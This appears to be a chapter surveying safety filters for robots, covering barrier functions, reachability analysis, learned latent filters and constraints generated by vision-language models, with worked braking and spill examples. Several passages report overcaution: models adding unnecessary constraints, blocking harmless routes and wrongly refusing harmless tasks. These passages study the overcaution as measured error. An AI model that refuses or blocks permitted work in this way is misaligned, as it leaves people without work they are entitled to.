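Everything outside the unsafe set makes up the *maximal safe set*. From any state in this set, some command keeps the system inside it, so the system can stay there indefinitely. Engineers often settle for a smaller set with the same property because it is easier to find. One example is the set of states in which the robot stands still and touches nothing, though a robot that never left this set would be useless.

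### Braking for a person

Suppose a household robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still 1.5 m ahead. The robot can brake at 2 m/s², and its specification requires a gap of at least 0.3 m, so any state with a smaller gap is in the failure set. That leaves 1.2 m for stopping. At speed v the robot needs v²/(2·2) metres to stop, so it can preserve the gap only if

v ≤ √(2 · 2 · 1.2) ≈ 2.19 m/s

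At 2.3 m/s and 1.5 m from the person, the robot has broken no rule, but it needs 1.32 m to stop, which would leave a gap of only 0.18 m. At 2.5 m/s from the same distance, it would hit the person at about 0.5 m/s even if it braked at full strength immediately. Both states are unsafe, although neither is a failure yet. The highest safe speed rises with distance from the person, from 1.41 m/s at 0.8 m to 3.29 m/s at 3 m, so a rule about speed alone or distance alone can't describe the unsafe set.

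### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) turns this reasoning into something a filter can check at every instant. It gives each state a number, which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for all others. For the braking robot, a suitable choice is

h = gap − 0.3 − v²/4

This is the stopping distance that the robot still has in reserve, in metres.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. Some later researchers required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is stricter than necessary. The robot would have to brake at full strength whenever it moved towards anyone, because it could never use up any of its reserve. The modern condition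 is looser:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α grows with h and equals zero when h does. In the simplest version, it is a constant k times h. The reserve may shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it runs low, and not at all once it reaches zero. In the simplest version, h stays on or above the curve h(0)·e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. If sensor noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the same condition makes it rise again.

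The command enters through dh/dt. In most robot models the acceleration depends linearly on the command, so the condition becomes a simple linear limit on what the motors may do. The filter then looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers can solve quickly enough to repeat every control cycle. A proposed command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

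For the braking robot, let a be the commanded acceleration. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = −v − va/2, and putting this into the condition leaves an upper limit:

a ≤ 2αh/v − 2

The table shows the limit when the person is 1.5 m away, for two values of α. Negative numbers mean the robot has to brake.

| Speed | Reserve h | Highest acceleration, α = 1 per second | Highest acceleration, α = 2 per second |
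|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.14 m | 2.55 m/s² | 7.10 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.95 m | −0.10 m/s² | 1.80 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.64 m | −1.15 m/s² | −0.30 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.20 m | −1.80 m/s² | −1.60 m/s² |
| 2.19 m/s | 0 m | −2.00 m/s² | −2.00 m/s² |

If the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the filter with α = 1 slows the robot slightly instead, while the filter with α = 2 allows the acceleration. Both settings preserve the 0.3 m gap, so the failure set alone can't determine which is better. The person in front of the robot may well prefer one, because the robot brakes later and harder with α = 2. A designer who picks α is therefore making a choice about human-centred safety, perhaps without realizing it.

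A more obvious barrier function, h = gap − 0.3, doesn't work here. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, the quantity the filter adjusts. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints for robots have this problem. One of their remedies is to put conditions on higher derivatives of h as well. In a simulation, they used this to keep a two-legged robot's feet on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would cause a fall. The other remedy is to pick an evasive manoeuvre, calculate what would happen if the robot began it now, and define h as the smallest margin along the way. Doing this with full braking gives the formula with v²/4.

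Finding a valid h is easy for braking in a straight line, but for most robots it is the difficult part. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and to scale poorly.

### Reachability and prediction

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the maximal safe set directly, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a barrier function. The engineer supplies a margin function ℓ(x) that is negative inside the failure set, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle. The method then treats the future as a game in which the robot tries to stay out of the failure set and the disturbance tries to push it in. It solves for a value V that satisfies

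V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

V is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbance. States with V < 0 make up the unsafe set. A filter built on V passes the planner's commands through unchanged until one would make V negative, then switches to the best escape, so it intervenes as rarely as any safe filter can. This switching can make the motion jerky near the boundary. A bigger drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, but an arm with seven joints has 14 if the state includes each joint's position and speed.

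*Predictive filters* avoid this by checking only what could happen from the robot's current state. Before the robot executes a command, the filter simulates the command followed by a fallback, such as braking to a stop. If the simulation reaches a known safe state without a failure, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, it performs the fallback that the filter verified one cycle earlier. When the model's predictions are uncertain, the filter can simulate the whole range of possible futures and require all of them to be safe. A poor fallback makes the filter too conservative, because it rejects every command from which that fallback would fail. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

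Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for places the robot has never seen. The filter rejects any command that would prevent the robot from stopping within the space its sensors have confirmed to be free. The area behind a door counts as occupied until the sensors confirm it is free. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment moves, so it doesn't cover a child who runs in through the door.

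### A safety layer under a generalist policy

None of these filters depends on where the proposed command came from. Hsu and colleagues call this a separation of safety from performance. One team can build the filter without knowing the task, while another builds the task policy without worrying about safety. This separation is attractive for foundation models because nobody can verify a network with billions of parameters.

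*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) applies such a layer to the commands from Octo, an open-source generalist robot policy. Policies like Octo learn by imitating expert demonstrations. Most demonstrations are safe, so the policy may learn some caution, but imitation doesn't guarantee safety. The layer uses ATACOM, a method from safe reinforcement learning that requires the robot's state, a model of the dynamics and safety conditions written as smooth functions. From these, ATACOM builds a mathematical surface of safe configurations and converts each proposed command into a movement along that surface. The policy needs no extra safety training.

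They tested the layer on a real arm playing air hockey. The arm had to keep its tool on the table surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. They first fine-tuned Octo on demonstrations from an expert that did not use ATACOM. During play, Octo proposed a velocity for the tool, conventional software converted it into joint velocities, and the safety layer corrected those before they reached the motors.

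With the layer in place, the robot complied with the constraints at every stage of fine-tuning tested, and it scored more goals as training went on. Without the layer, it violated the constraints heavily and scored less often. Its violations also increased with more training even though the demonstrations were safe, which suggests that imitating safe behaviour is not enough to make a robot safe.

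However, an air hockey table is close to factory conditions. The policy received the puck's position and speed as direct inputs, nothing in the setup changed, and the list of constraints fits in one sentence. Tölle and colleagues assume that practitioners know their robot's safety requirements and can write them down, though they concede that covering a whole scene can be demanding. Some requirements, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves, are hard to express in this form, and some researchers derive them from language instead.

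### Spills, toppling and other hazards without an equation

To write "do not spill the sweets" as a set of physical states, an engineer would have to track every sweet in the bag and model how the bag deforms when the robot pulls on it. But people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore have the robot learn its failure set from labelled images. They build the resulting *latent safety filter* in four steps.

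1. They record camera images and commands while the robot handles the objects, including attempts that go wrong. With these recordings they train a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how a command will change it.
2. They label the images as safe or failed, by hand in the experiments on the real robot, and train a classifier that gives a negative number for failures. This classifier takes the place of the margin function ℓ.
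3. They solve the reachability equation with the world model's predictions as the dynamics. A latent state can have hundreds of dimensions, far too many for an exact solution, so reinforcement learning approximates V along with an escape policy. The training runs inside the world model, and the robot doesn't have to spill anything more.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow from the proposed command. If V there is above a small positive threshold, the command passes. Otherwise the escape policy takes control.

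The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.987 for a learned filter that received the car's true position. Of 250 starting states where safety was possible, the escape policy kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for the filter with the true position.

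In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a ban on contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the final image, in which the blocks had already fallen. The learned unsafe set included the state at step 14, when the blocks were just starting to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the rate of toppled blocks from 36% to 20% and raised the rate of safe successes from 64% to 80%. A rival method that limits the estimated risk of each action, at its stricter setting, still let blocks fall in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

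The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of the arm grasping the bag without a spill and 150 with one. To create a policy that would reliably spill the sweets, the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which an expert lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and three of those spills involved a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle over 15 runs without the filter and one over 15 runs with it, so the filter did not prevent spills by blocking every action.

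With four spills in 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true spill rate is about 8% to 55%. The filter still worked when the researchers used green and purple Skittles bags or put a black cloth on the table, but it did not prevent spills from bags of Classic or Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and more papery. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the earlier ones, but the world model had no data from which to predict how they would move.

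### A constraint in the form of a picture

A latent safety filter needs retraining whenever someone adds a constraint. A household might want the robot to keep crumbs away from the left side of the table today and sweep them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time by supplying an image of it.

The system converts the image into a latent state and counts the robot's current state as a failure if the similarity between the two exceeds a threshold. Comparing latent states directly worked poorly, so the researchers train an extra network, called a projector, to pick out the features that matter for safety. They train the filter with random images from the world model's data as constraints, to prepare it for whichever image the user later picks. They then use labelled examples to set the similarity threshold so that the system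 should detect a chosen share of real failures, such as 90%.

In a simulated driving task, this adaptable filter performed about as well as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Its F1 score was 0.971, compared with 0.980 for the fixed filter, and its escape policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8%. Without the projector, however, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) dropped from 94% to 76%.

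Agrawal and colleagues then had a person steer a Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. They recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter on. In fewer than 2% of cases, the chocolates came closer to the forbidden region than the threshold allowed. The researchers also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each for one region. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

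A picture is an ambiguous specification. A photograph of chocolates at the edge of a table could mean "nothing may lie here", "nothing may fall off" or "keep chocolate away from the dog". Agrawal and colleagues fixed the interpretation in advance by training AnySafe's projector on the positions of the objects in the images. The user can therefore change where the forbidden region is, but not the kind of failure the picture stands for. The system also handles only images that the world model saw in training. The calibration applies to the similarity measure, but the filter acts on the learned value V. The researchers use the same threshold for both, assuming that the errors in V are small.

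### How far the guarantee reaches

A safety filter with a hand-written model guarantees that the robot will never enter the failure set if the state, the dynamics and the failure set are all correct. Hsu and colleagues consider it a fundamental misinterpretation to read this conditional guarantee as a claim of absolute safety.

Each of these conditions can fail for the robot that brakes in front of a person. On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s² of braking, a robot moving at 2.19 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.55 m/s. If there is a 0.1 s delay between the camera and the brakes, the robot travels 0.22 m before braking, which is most of the margin. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the speed limit drops to about 1.41 m/s, but the original model can't account for this because its state doesn't include the person's speed. And since the failure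 set is defined only by the gap, an emergency stop that throws coffee over the person would count as a success.

The guarantee can cover the wet floor and the walking person if an engineer treats them as disturbances and plans for the worst case, but this makes the robot slower. If the filter always assumes wet-floor braking, the robot's speed limit falls from 2.19 to 1.90 m/s, even on dry floors. Worst-case assumptions about people can stop a robot from moving at all, which roboticists call the *freezing robot* problem. The alternative is to guarantee that failures are rare. Hsu and colleagues think this is appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for high-stakes uses such as driving. By that reasoning, a home robot might need a worst-case guarantee when it carries boiling soup but not when it carries towels.

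With a learned unsafe set, even the conditional guarantee is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues explain that a perfect solution of their equation would still give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In practice they claim no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can all contain errors. Some of these errors only make the robot too cautious. When they trained a world model on data from a car that had only driven straight or turned left, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

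Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that the usual safety value reflects an action's average outcome, so it can overestimate safety when an unlucky outcome occurs. Its method, LUCID, plans against the worst outcomes that are still plausible given the data. In tests with randomised physical parameters, LUCID intervened more often than the ordinary filter and had fewer failures.

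Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied what happens when the world changes after training. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The existing latent filters they tested let the car collide. One filter treated disagreement within a group of predictors as a sign of trouble, but predictors that share a bias can agree and all be wrong. Their disagreement stayed low across the slippery zone.

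Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one implied by the next camera image. When recent predictions have been poor, it evaluates safety over a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. In the slippery zone the prediction error rose, and the filter steered the car away in time. The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter covers, not how often the car crashes. The method also needs a prediction error that is observable before the harm occurs. A car that slides for a few metres produces one, but a paper bag that holds firm until it tears might not.

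Researchers can also give a learned filter a statistical guarantee through *conformal calibration*, which sets the filter's threshold using examples it wasn't trained on. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use examples of hazardous actions to set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazardous action with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained classifier, provided that new hazards come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. It wouldn't cover bags of M&Ms if the filter was calibrated on Skittles. The method also needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 recorded hazards, and 0.1% takes at least 999. A laboratory can collect that many examples of spilled sweets in a few days, but nobody would collect examples of children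 being scalded that way.

A filter can satisfy this bound by refusing almost everything, so Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a filter has to refuse. That number depends on the latent state. A world model learns to predict what happens next, so its encoder may discard details that matter for safety. If a safe situation and a hazardous one share a latent state, the filter must treat them alike, and a filter that rarely accepts hazards will refuse the safe one too. In a simulated task where a ball had to get past a block, the filter that refused the fewest safe actions used a second encoder trained only on safety labels.

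A second encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information that the camera never recorded. A hot mug and a cold one can look identical in an ordinary image. A filter that receives only such images has to treat every mug as hot, or it will sometimes let the robot carry a scalding drink over someone's lap.

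## Turning the meaning of a scene into motion limits

A camera can show that a robot is holding a mug over a laptop, even if it can't tell whether the mug is hot. A person can see the problem from that alone, but a safety filter needs coordinates because its barrier function scores positions. The system must first convert the names "mug" and "laptop" into a region of space that the filter can keep the arm out of.

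Two research groups have used foundation models to turn the meaning of a scene into motion limits, one for a robot arm at a table and the other for a four-legged robot that walks through buildings. Both systems finish with a barrier function and a quadratic program that changes the proposed command as little as the constraints allow. They differ in how they turn an image into a constraint.

### From a scan of the table to a column of air

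The system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first maps the scene from 50 to 200 pictures, taken by a camera that records depth as well as colour. It divides each picture into objects and merges the views of each object into a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points on the object's surface. It then names each object by using CLIP, the network that matches images to text, to find the closest match in a fixed list of categories.

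The language model GPT-4o then receives the names of the object in the gripper and one object on the table, along with a short description of the scene, but not the pictures. It is prompted to identify which of 12 spatial relations between the two objects (including "above", "under" and "around") would be unsafe, whether the arm should move with extra care near the object on the table, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water in the gripper and a laptop on the table, it answers that "above" is unsafe and that the arm should move with extra care and not rotate the cup.

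How the model is prompted greatly affects how accurately it identifies constraints. Brunke and colleagues wrote a test set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they had the model list all the constraints in one reply, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of what it listed was correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the 99% may be optimistic for an unfamiliar kitchen. At 60% precision, the model adds two unnecessary constraints for every three correct ones. The extra constraints make the robot more cautious, but with too many forbidden regions it may not be able to move across the table.

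Each kind of answer changes a different part of the filter. For "above", the software copies the laptop's point cloud, lifts the copy out of the arm's reach and fits a smooth, box-like shape called a *superquadric* around both. The result is a column of air standing on the laptop. Suppose the column is 40 cm by 30 cm and 1.2 m tall. With x, y and z measured in metres from its centre, one suitable shape is

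g = (x/0.20)⁴ + (y/0.15)⁴ + (z/0.60)⁴

The value of g is 1 on the surface of the column and larger outside it, so the barrier function is h = g − 1. A gripper 25 cm from the centre along the x-axis has h = 1.44. At 19 cm it would be inside the column, with h = −0.19.

The answer about care sets how quickly h may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues capped this rate at h² normally and at h²/4 when the arm had to move cautiously. These caps give the following speed limits for a gripper moving straight towards the laptop at mid-height in the illustrative column above.

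| Distance from the column | Normal speed limit | Cautious speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 141 cm/s | 35 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 24 cm/s | 6 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 5.3 cm/s | 1.3 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0.2 cm/s | 0.05 cm/s |

The speed limits come from the shape of the column and the function the designers picked, not from how water behaves. A boxier shape would give different limits at the same distances.

The limit on rotation is weaker than the other two. The filter adds one penalty when the gripper turns away from the angle at which it picked up the cup, and another when it turns quickly. Brunke and colleagues used penalties because a strict limit could leave the quadratic program with no solution. The filter can therefore tilt the cup if that is the only way to avoid a collision.

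### A dry sponge and a cup of water

To test the filter, people steered a Franka arm by remote control, five times for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The researchers measured the share of time the arm violated any constraint, including collision and joint-limit constraints. The table gives the averages for five of the combinations.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
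|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The first two rows show the effect of meaning most clearly because the books are the same and only the held object differs. A collision filter is enough when the robot holds the sponge, but it allowed violations almost two thirds of the time when the robot held the cup. The semantic filter also reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75% when the rotation penalty was on.

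On their project page, Brunke and colleagues describe a longer run on a table with 17 objects. The arm first carries the sponge from left to right over the laptop at normal speed. It then carries the cup of water from right to left, moving slowly around the laptop and keeping the cup nearly level. The extra constraints switch off once the arm has put the cup down.

The filter also worked with learned controllers in a real kitchen. The researchers trained policies for five transport tasks that would be unsafe to complete, and the filter stopped the policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow people down in a small user study on moving bottles. They completed 132 transfers an hour when they steered the arm with the filter on, and 120 with it off.

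The zeros in the table mean that the arm violated none of the constraints that Brunke and colleagues' own system had generated. If the language model had failed to list "above" for the laptop, the arm could have carried water over the keyboard and still scored 0%. The table is good evidence that the filter obeys its constraints, but only the prompt test, with its results of 99% and 60%, provides evidence that they are the right constraints. Neither experiment measured spills. The scenes were also static apart from what the robot moved, so the experiments did not test what happens when someone moves the laptop after the scan.

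### "Do not carry water over electronics"

By the time it reaches the motors, the six-word rule a person would give the robot has become a region (the laptop's outline), a height (from the laptop to beyond the arm's reach) and a preferred angle for the gripper. The table shows how each part of the rule is translated.

| Part of the rule | What the robot checks | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
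| "water" | The name of the held object in the prompt | How full the cup is, and whether it has a lid |
| "electronics" | Objects whose closest label is a device | A phone under a newspaper |
| "over" | Whether the gripper is inside the column | The width of the cup, a shelf in between, water that runs along the table |
| "carry" | The time during which the robot holds the cup | A full cup left standing beside the laptop |
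| The unstated aim of not spilling | The gripper's angle and rotation speed | Water that sloshes when the arm brakes |

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues address some of these gaps in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026). Brunke and colleagues' barrier applies to a single point on the gripper, so half the width of the cup can hang over the laptop while that point is still outside the column. The 2026 method draws a box around the held object and checks its corners, its centre and the centres of its faces. Its column has a fixed maximum height. It also gives the model the picture and the instruction instead of a list of object names, and first asks it whether the robot should do the task at all. For example, no route makes it safe to put a metal cup in a microwave, so a region of forbidden space is the wrong form for that rule.

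A column that extends upwards without limit includes the space above the shelf, even though the shelf would catch the water. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) spreads risk from the laptop only along paths through free space. The method compares the straight-line distance to the laptop with the length of the shortest path around any obstacles. If the cup is 30 cm above the laptop but the shortest path around the shelf is 90 cm, the weight for that position drops to a third, and the longer path reduces the risk further. The motion planner treats the risk as a penalty to keep low, so a robot with no better route may still cross the risky region.

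Tilt is the most misleading part of the translation, because an upright cup can still spill. Suppose a cup is 8 cm across and filled with water to 1 cm below the rim. At rest, it spills when tilted about 14°. When the cup brakes at 2 m/s², the rate assumed for the household robot in the previous section, the water surface settles at 11.5° to the horizontal even if the cup stays upright. If the braking starts suddenly, the water first swings well past that angle.

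Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a Franka arm carrying water in an open cylinder. They set a 5° limit on the angle between the water surface and the container. With a controller that braked smoothly but had no model of the liquid, the angle reached between 8° and 26°. With their own controller, which treats the water as a pendulum, it reached between 5.0° and 6.2°. From one of the two stopping points, however, the gentler stop took about 1 second, compared with 0.7 seconds for the ordinary one. When a child runs towards the arm, the rule against spilling conflicts with the rule against collisions, and somebody has to decide how much extra stopping time to allow to prevent a spill.

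Better geometry would not close the last gap in the table, the cup left beside the laptop, because the constraints switch off when the gripper releases the cup. An elbow can then knock it over. A rule that still applied after the release would need some record of what the robot has done, and temporal logic is used to write such rules.

An alternative to geometric limits is to ask a vision-language model whether the current picture shows a failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested 11 models on 250 pictures in which the robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures. The paper also describes a filter trained to take the rule as text along with the camera images. In a pick-and-place task, the filter cut collisions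 with forbidden objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Limits stated as regions and distances lose part of the scene's meaning, but for now they are far easier to enforce.

### Rules from the robot's own camera

An arm bolted to a table can scan its surroundings before it starts work, which a robot entering an unfamiliar building cannot do. One solution is for a person to supply the rules. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), the user states a constraint in ordinary language, and the system finds the objects mentioned and enforces the constraint while the robot drives. That works if the user knows what is in the building. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues designed a system, CORE, to work out the rules as the robot goes. It starts with no map or list of hazards, only a general instruction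 to behave safely.

CORE sends images from the robot's camera to a vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B. The prompt describes broad categories, such as objects that signal danger around them and surfaces meant for travel, without naming specific objects. The model first writes a short justification, then lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators. ON(floor) marks a surface the robot may use, and NEAR(table) marks a solid object. AROUND(wet_floor_sign) marks the area around the sign as dangerous too. BETWEEN(cone) marks the gaps in a row of traffic cones as unsafe, which a collision filter would treat as passable.

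The grounding step finds these objects in the picture, outlines them and converts each operator into a set of pixels. For AROUND it enlarges the outline, and for BETWEEN it fills in the space that the objects enclose. CORE then uses depth readings to place the pixels on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. It keeps a running count of the safe and unsafe points in each cell, and treats the cell as safe if at least half of its points are safe. The barrier function h is the distance in metres to the edge of the safe area. CORE lets the robot approach that edge at no more than 0.25h metres per second, so the limit is 25 cm/s when the robot is a metre away and 5 cm/s when it is 20 cm away.

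Two details of the grounding show how much engineering convenience can shape a constraint. The margin for AROUND is a 50-pixel kernel, which widens the outline by roughly 25 pixels on each side. With the real robot's camera, that is about 14 cm on each side of a sign 3 m away and 32 cm on each side of one 7 m away. The size of the danger zone therefore depends on where the robot took the picture, and a forklift gets the same pixel margin as a wet floor. The vote in each grid cell can also preserve a mistake, because two pictures that wrongly mark a patch as ordinary floor may outvote a third that correctly marks it as dangerous.

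### What the 90% guarantee assumes

Ravichandran and colleagues prove a bound on how often the robot will enter an unsafe region that it has failed to detect. Let r be the distance to the nearest such region. The proof follows the quantity

D = c / (r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D rises as the robot gets closer to the unseen hazard and reaches c/ℓ when it arrives. Each new picture gives the system another chance to detect the hazard, which lowers the expected value of D. If the robot takes enough pictures to keep that expected value below a fraction δ − γ of c/ℓ, a result called Ville's inequality limits the probability that D ever reaches c/ℓ to δ − γ. The remaining γ covers situations in which the assumed detection rate doesn't hold, so the total risk is at most δ. With c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the values in the paper, D equals 10 on arrival, and a 90% guarantee requires an expected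 value of no more than 1.

The guarantee therefore depends on how many pictures the model can process during the approach and how often it detects a hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues assume a distance of 4 m, a top speed of 0.35 m/s and about 3 seconds per picture, which allows three pictures. Gemma detected 85% of the unsafe regions in a test on 100 images, but they assume 75% to be cautious. At that rate, if the three attempts are independent, all of them would miss the hazard 1.6% of the time.

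Successive pictures may not give the model independent chances to detect a hazard. If it misses a wet-floor sign because of the lighting, it will probably miss it again 3 seconds later. The theorem allows for this through γ, and the main text describes reserving a third of the permitted risk for such cases, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't conservative. If the model never detects a quarter of hazards, extra pictures don't help with those, and the guarantee drops to 75%. The timing is also optimistic, because the reasoning step took 4.4 seconds on average when they measured it, which leaves time for two pictures instead of three.

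The proof also assumes that a new picture never reveals that the robot is already in an unsafe area. The robot therefore has to detect a hazard before reaching it, because the filter can do nothing about a hazard detected too late.

### How CORE did, and why it failed

In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues ran 12 tasks five times each in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential setting. In half the tasks, the ordinary controller tried to drive the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as past a row of cones, close to a working forklift or across a lawn. The other half were harmless, so the filter was supposed to let the robot through. For comparison, they also tested a version that received the correct rules in advance and another that used general rules a language model had written before the robot set out.

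| Method | Harmless tasks completed, of 30 | Unsafe tasks prevented, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with correct rules supplied | 30 | 29 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| Rules written before departure | 28 | 5 |
| Collision avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

The gap between 28 and 5 is the best evidence for deriving the rules from the scene. Rules written in advance were generic, such as an instruction to avoid "hazard indicators", and helped only when the scene contained something as obvious as a large warning sign.

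CORE failed three times. In two of the runs, the model recognised the hazard too late. One of its errors was in the hospital, where it listed a rubbish bin and a table as obstacles but left out a plainly visible wet-floor sign and described the floor as traversable. It got the same task right in the other four runs. In the third failure, noisy depth readings created a false obstacle that blocked a harmless route.

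Accuracy on the 100 test images varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B got 88% of regions right overall, and the smaller 12B version got 75% in about half the time. Qwen3-VL 30B also got 75% but took 26.6 seconds per image, during which the robot could travel 9 m. A small Llava model scored zero because it never produced output in the required format. Removing the definitions of the operators from the prompt lowered Gemma's accuracy on unsafe regions from 85% to 80%. Removing the written justification lowered accuracy on safe regions from 91% to 61%, so the robot would have lost much of the floor it was allowed to use.

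CORE then ran on a Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, completing 13 of 15 harmless tasks and preventing 13 of 15 unsafe ones. The collision filter again prevented none. In one of CORE's four failures, the model imposed an overly strict rule and blocked a harmless route. The others came from misdetected objects and misplaced boundaries. Grounding caused more trouble here than reasoning did, probably because real depth cameras are noisier than simulated ones. A result of 13 out of 15 is consistent with the promised 90%, but also with a true rate of 60%.

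### Exact enforcement of the wrong constraint

Across CORE's 90 trials, in simulation and on the Spot, none of the seven failures came from the barrier function. The robot stayed within its boundaries every time, and the harm or obstruction resulted from where those boundaries were placed. The collision filter also enforced its constraints without fault, but it stopped none of the 45 unsafe tasks. Tsai and colleagues conclude from these trials that even a reliable filter cannot guard against relationships its rule doesn't capture.

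The experiments made enforcement easy. Both robots moved slowly under direct velocity control, and the Spot could always satisfy its filter by standing still. Enforcement would be harder on a fast robot or one that falls over when it stops. There were no enforcement failures in 90 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Even so, all the errors that occurred were in perception and interpretation, where control theory gives no assurance.

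When the model overlooks the wet-floor sign, h stays well above zero as the robot walks into the puddle, and the log records no violation. An evaluator can't detect a missing constraint from the log, so they need an independent list of the correct constraints, like the hand-written answers that Brunke and colleagues used to test their prompts.

Better models should miss fewer constraints. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested how well seven models named hazards between objects when given a fixed set of safety functions to call. GPT-4o missed 7.5% of the hazards and GPT-6 missed 3.8%, but Claude Fable 5.1, also newer than GPT-4o, missed 10.8%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in free text, it missed 0.7% of the hazards but wrongly refused 10.9% of the tasks. With the safety functions, it wrongly refused 0.8% of the tasks but missed 23.6% of the hazards.

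## Robot constitutions and tests of common-sense safety

GPT-4o could warn that water should not pass above a laptop because engineers had given it 12 spatial relations to choose from, but many household rules have little to do with where objects are. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, throw away a wedding ring or leave the kitchen with the stove on. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for these common-sense constraints, which are too numerous to list. The paper proposes to cover them with a *robot constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of a foundation model's prompt. The model then judges whether a proposed action breaks the rules, or takes them into account when choosing actions.

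Most of these rules concern decision safety. A constitution states them without converting them into distances or speeds. The model receives something close to the household's own definition of safety and has to determine what that definition forbids in each scene.

### From Asimov's laws to a prompt

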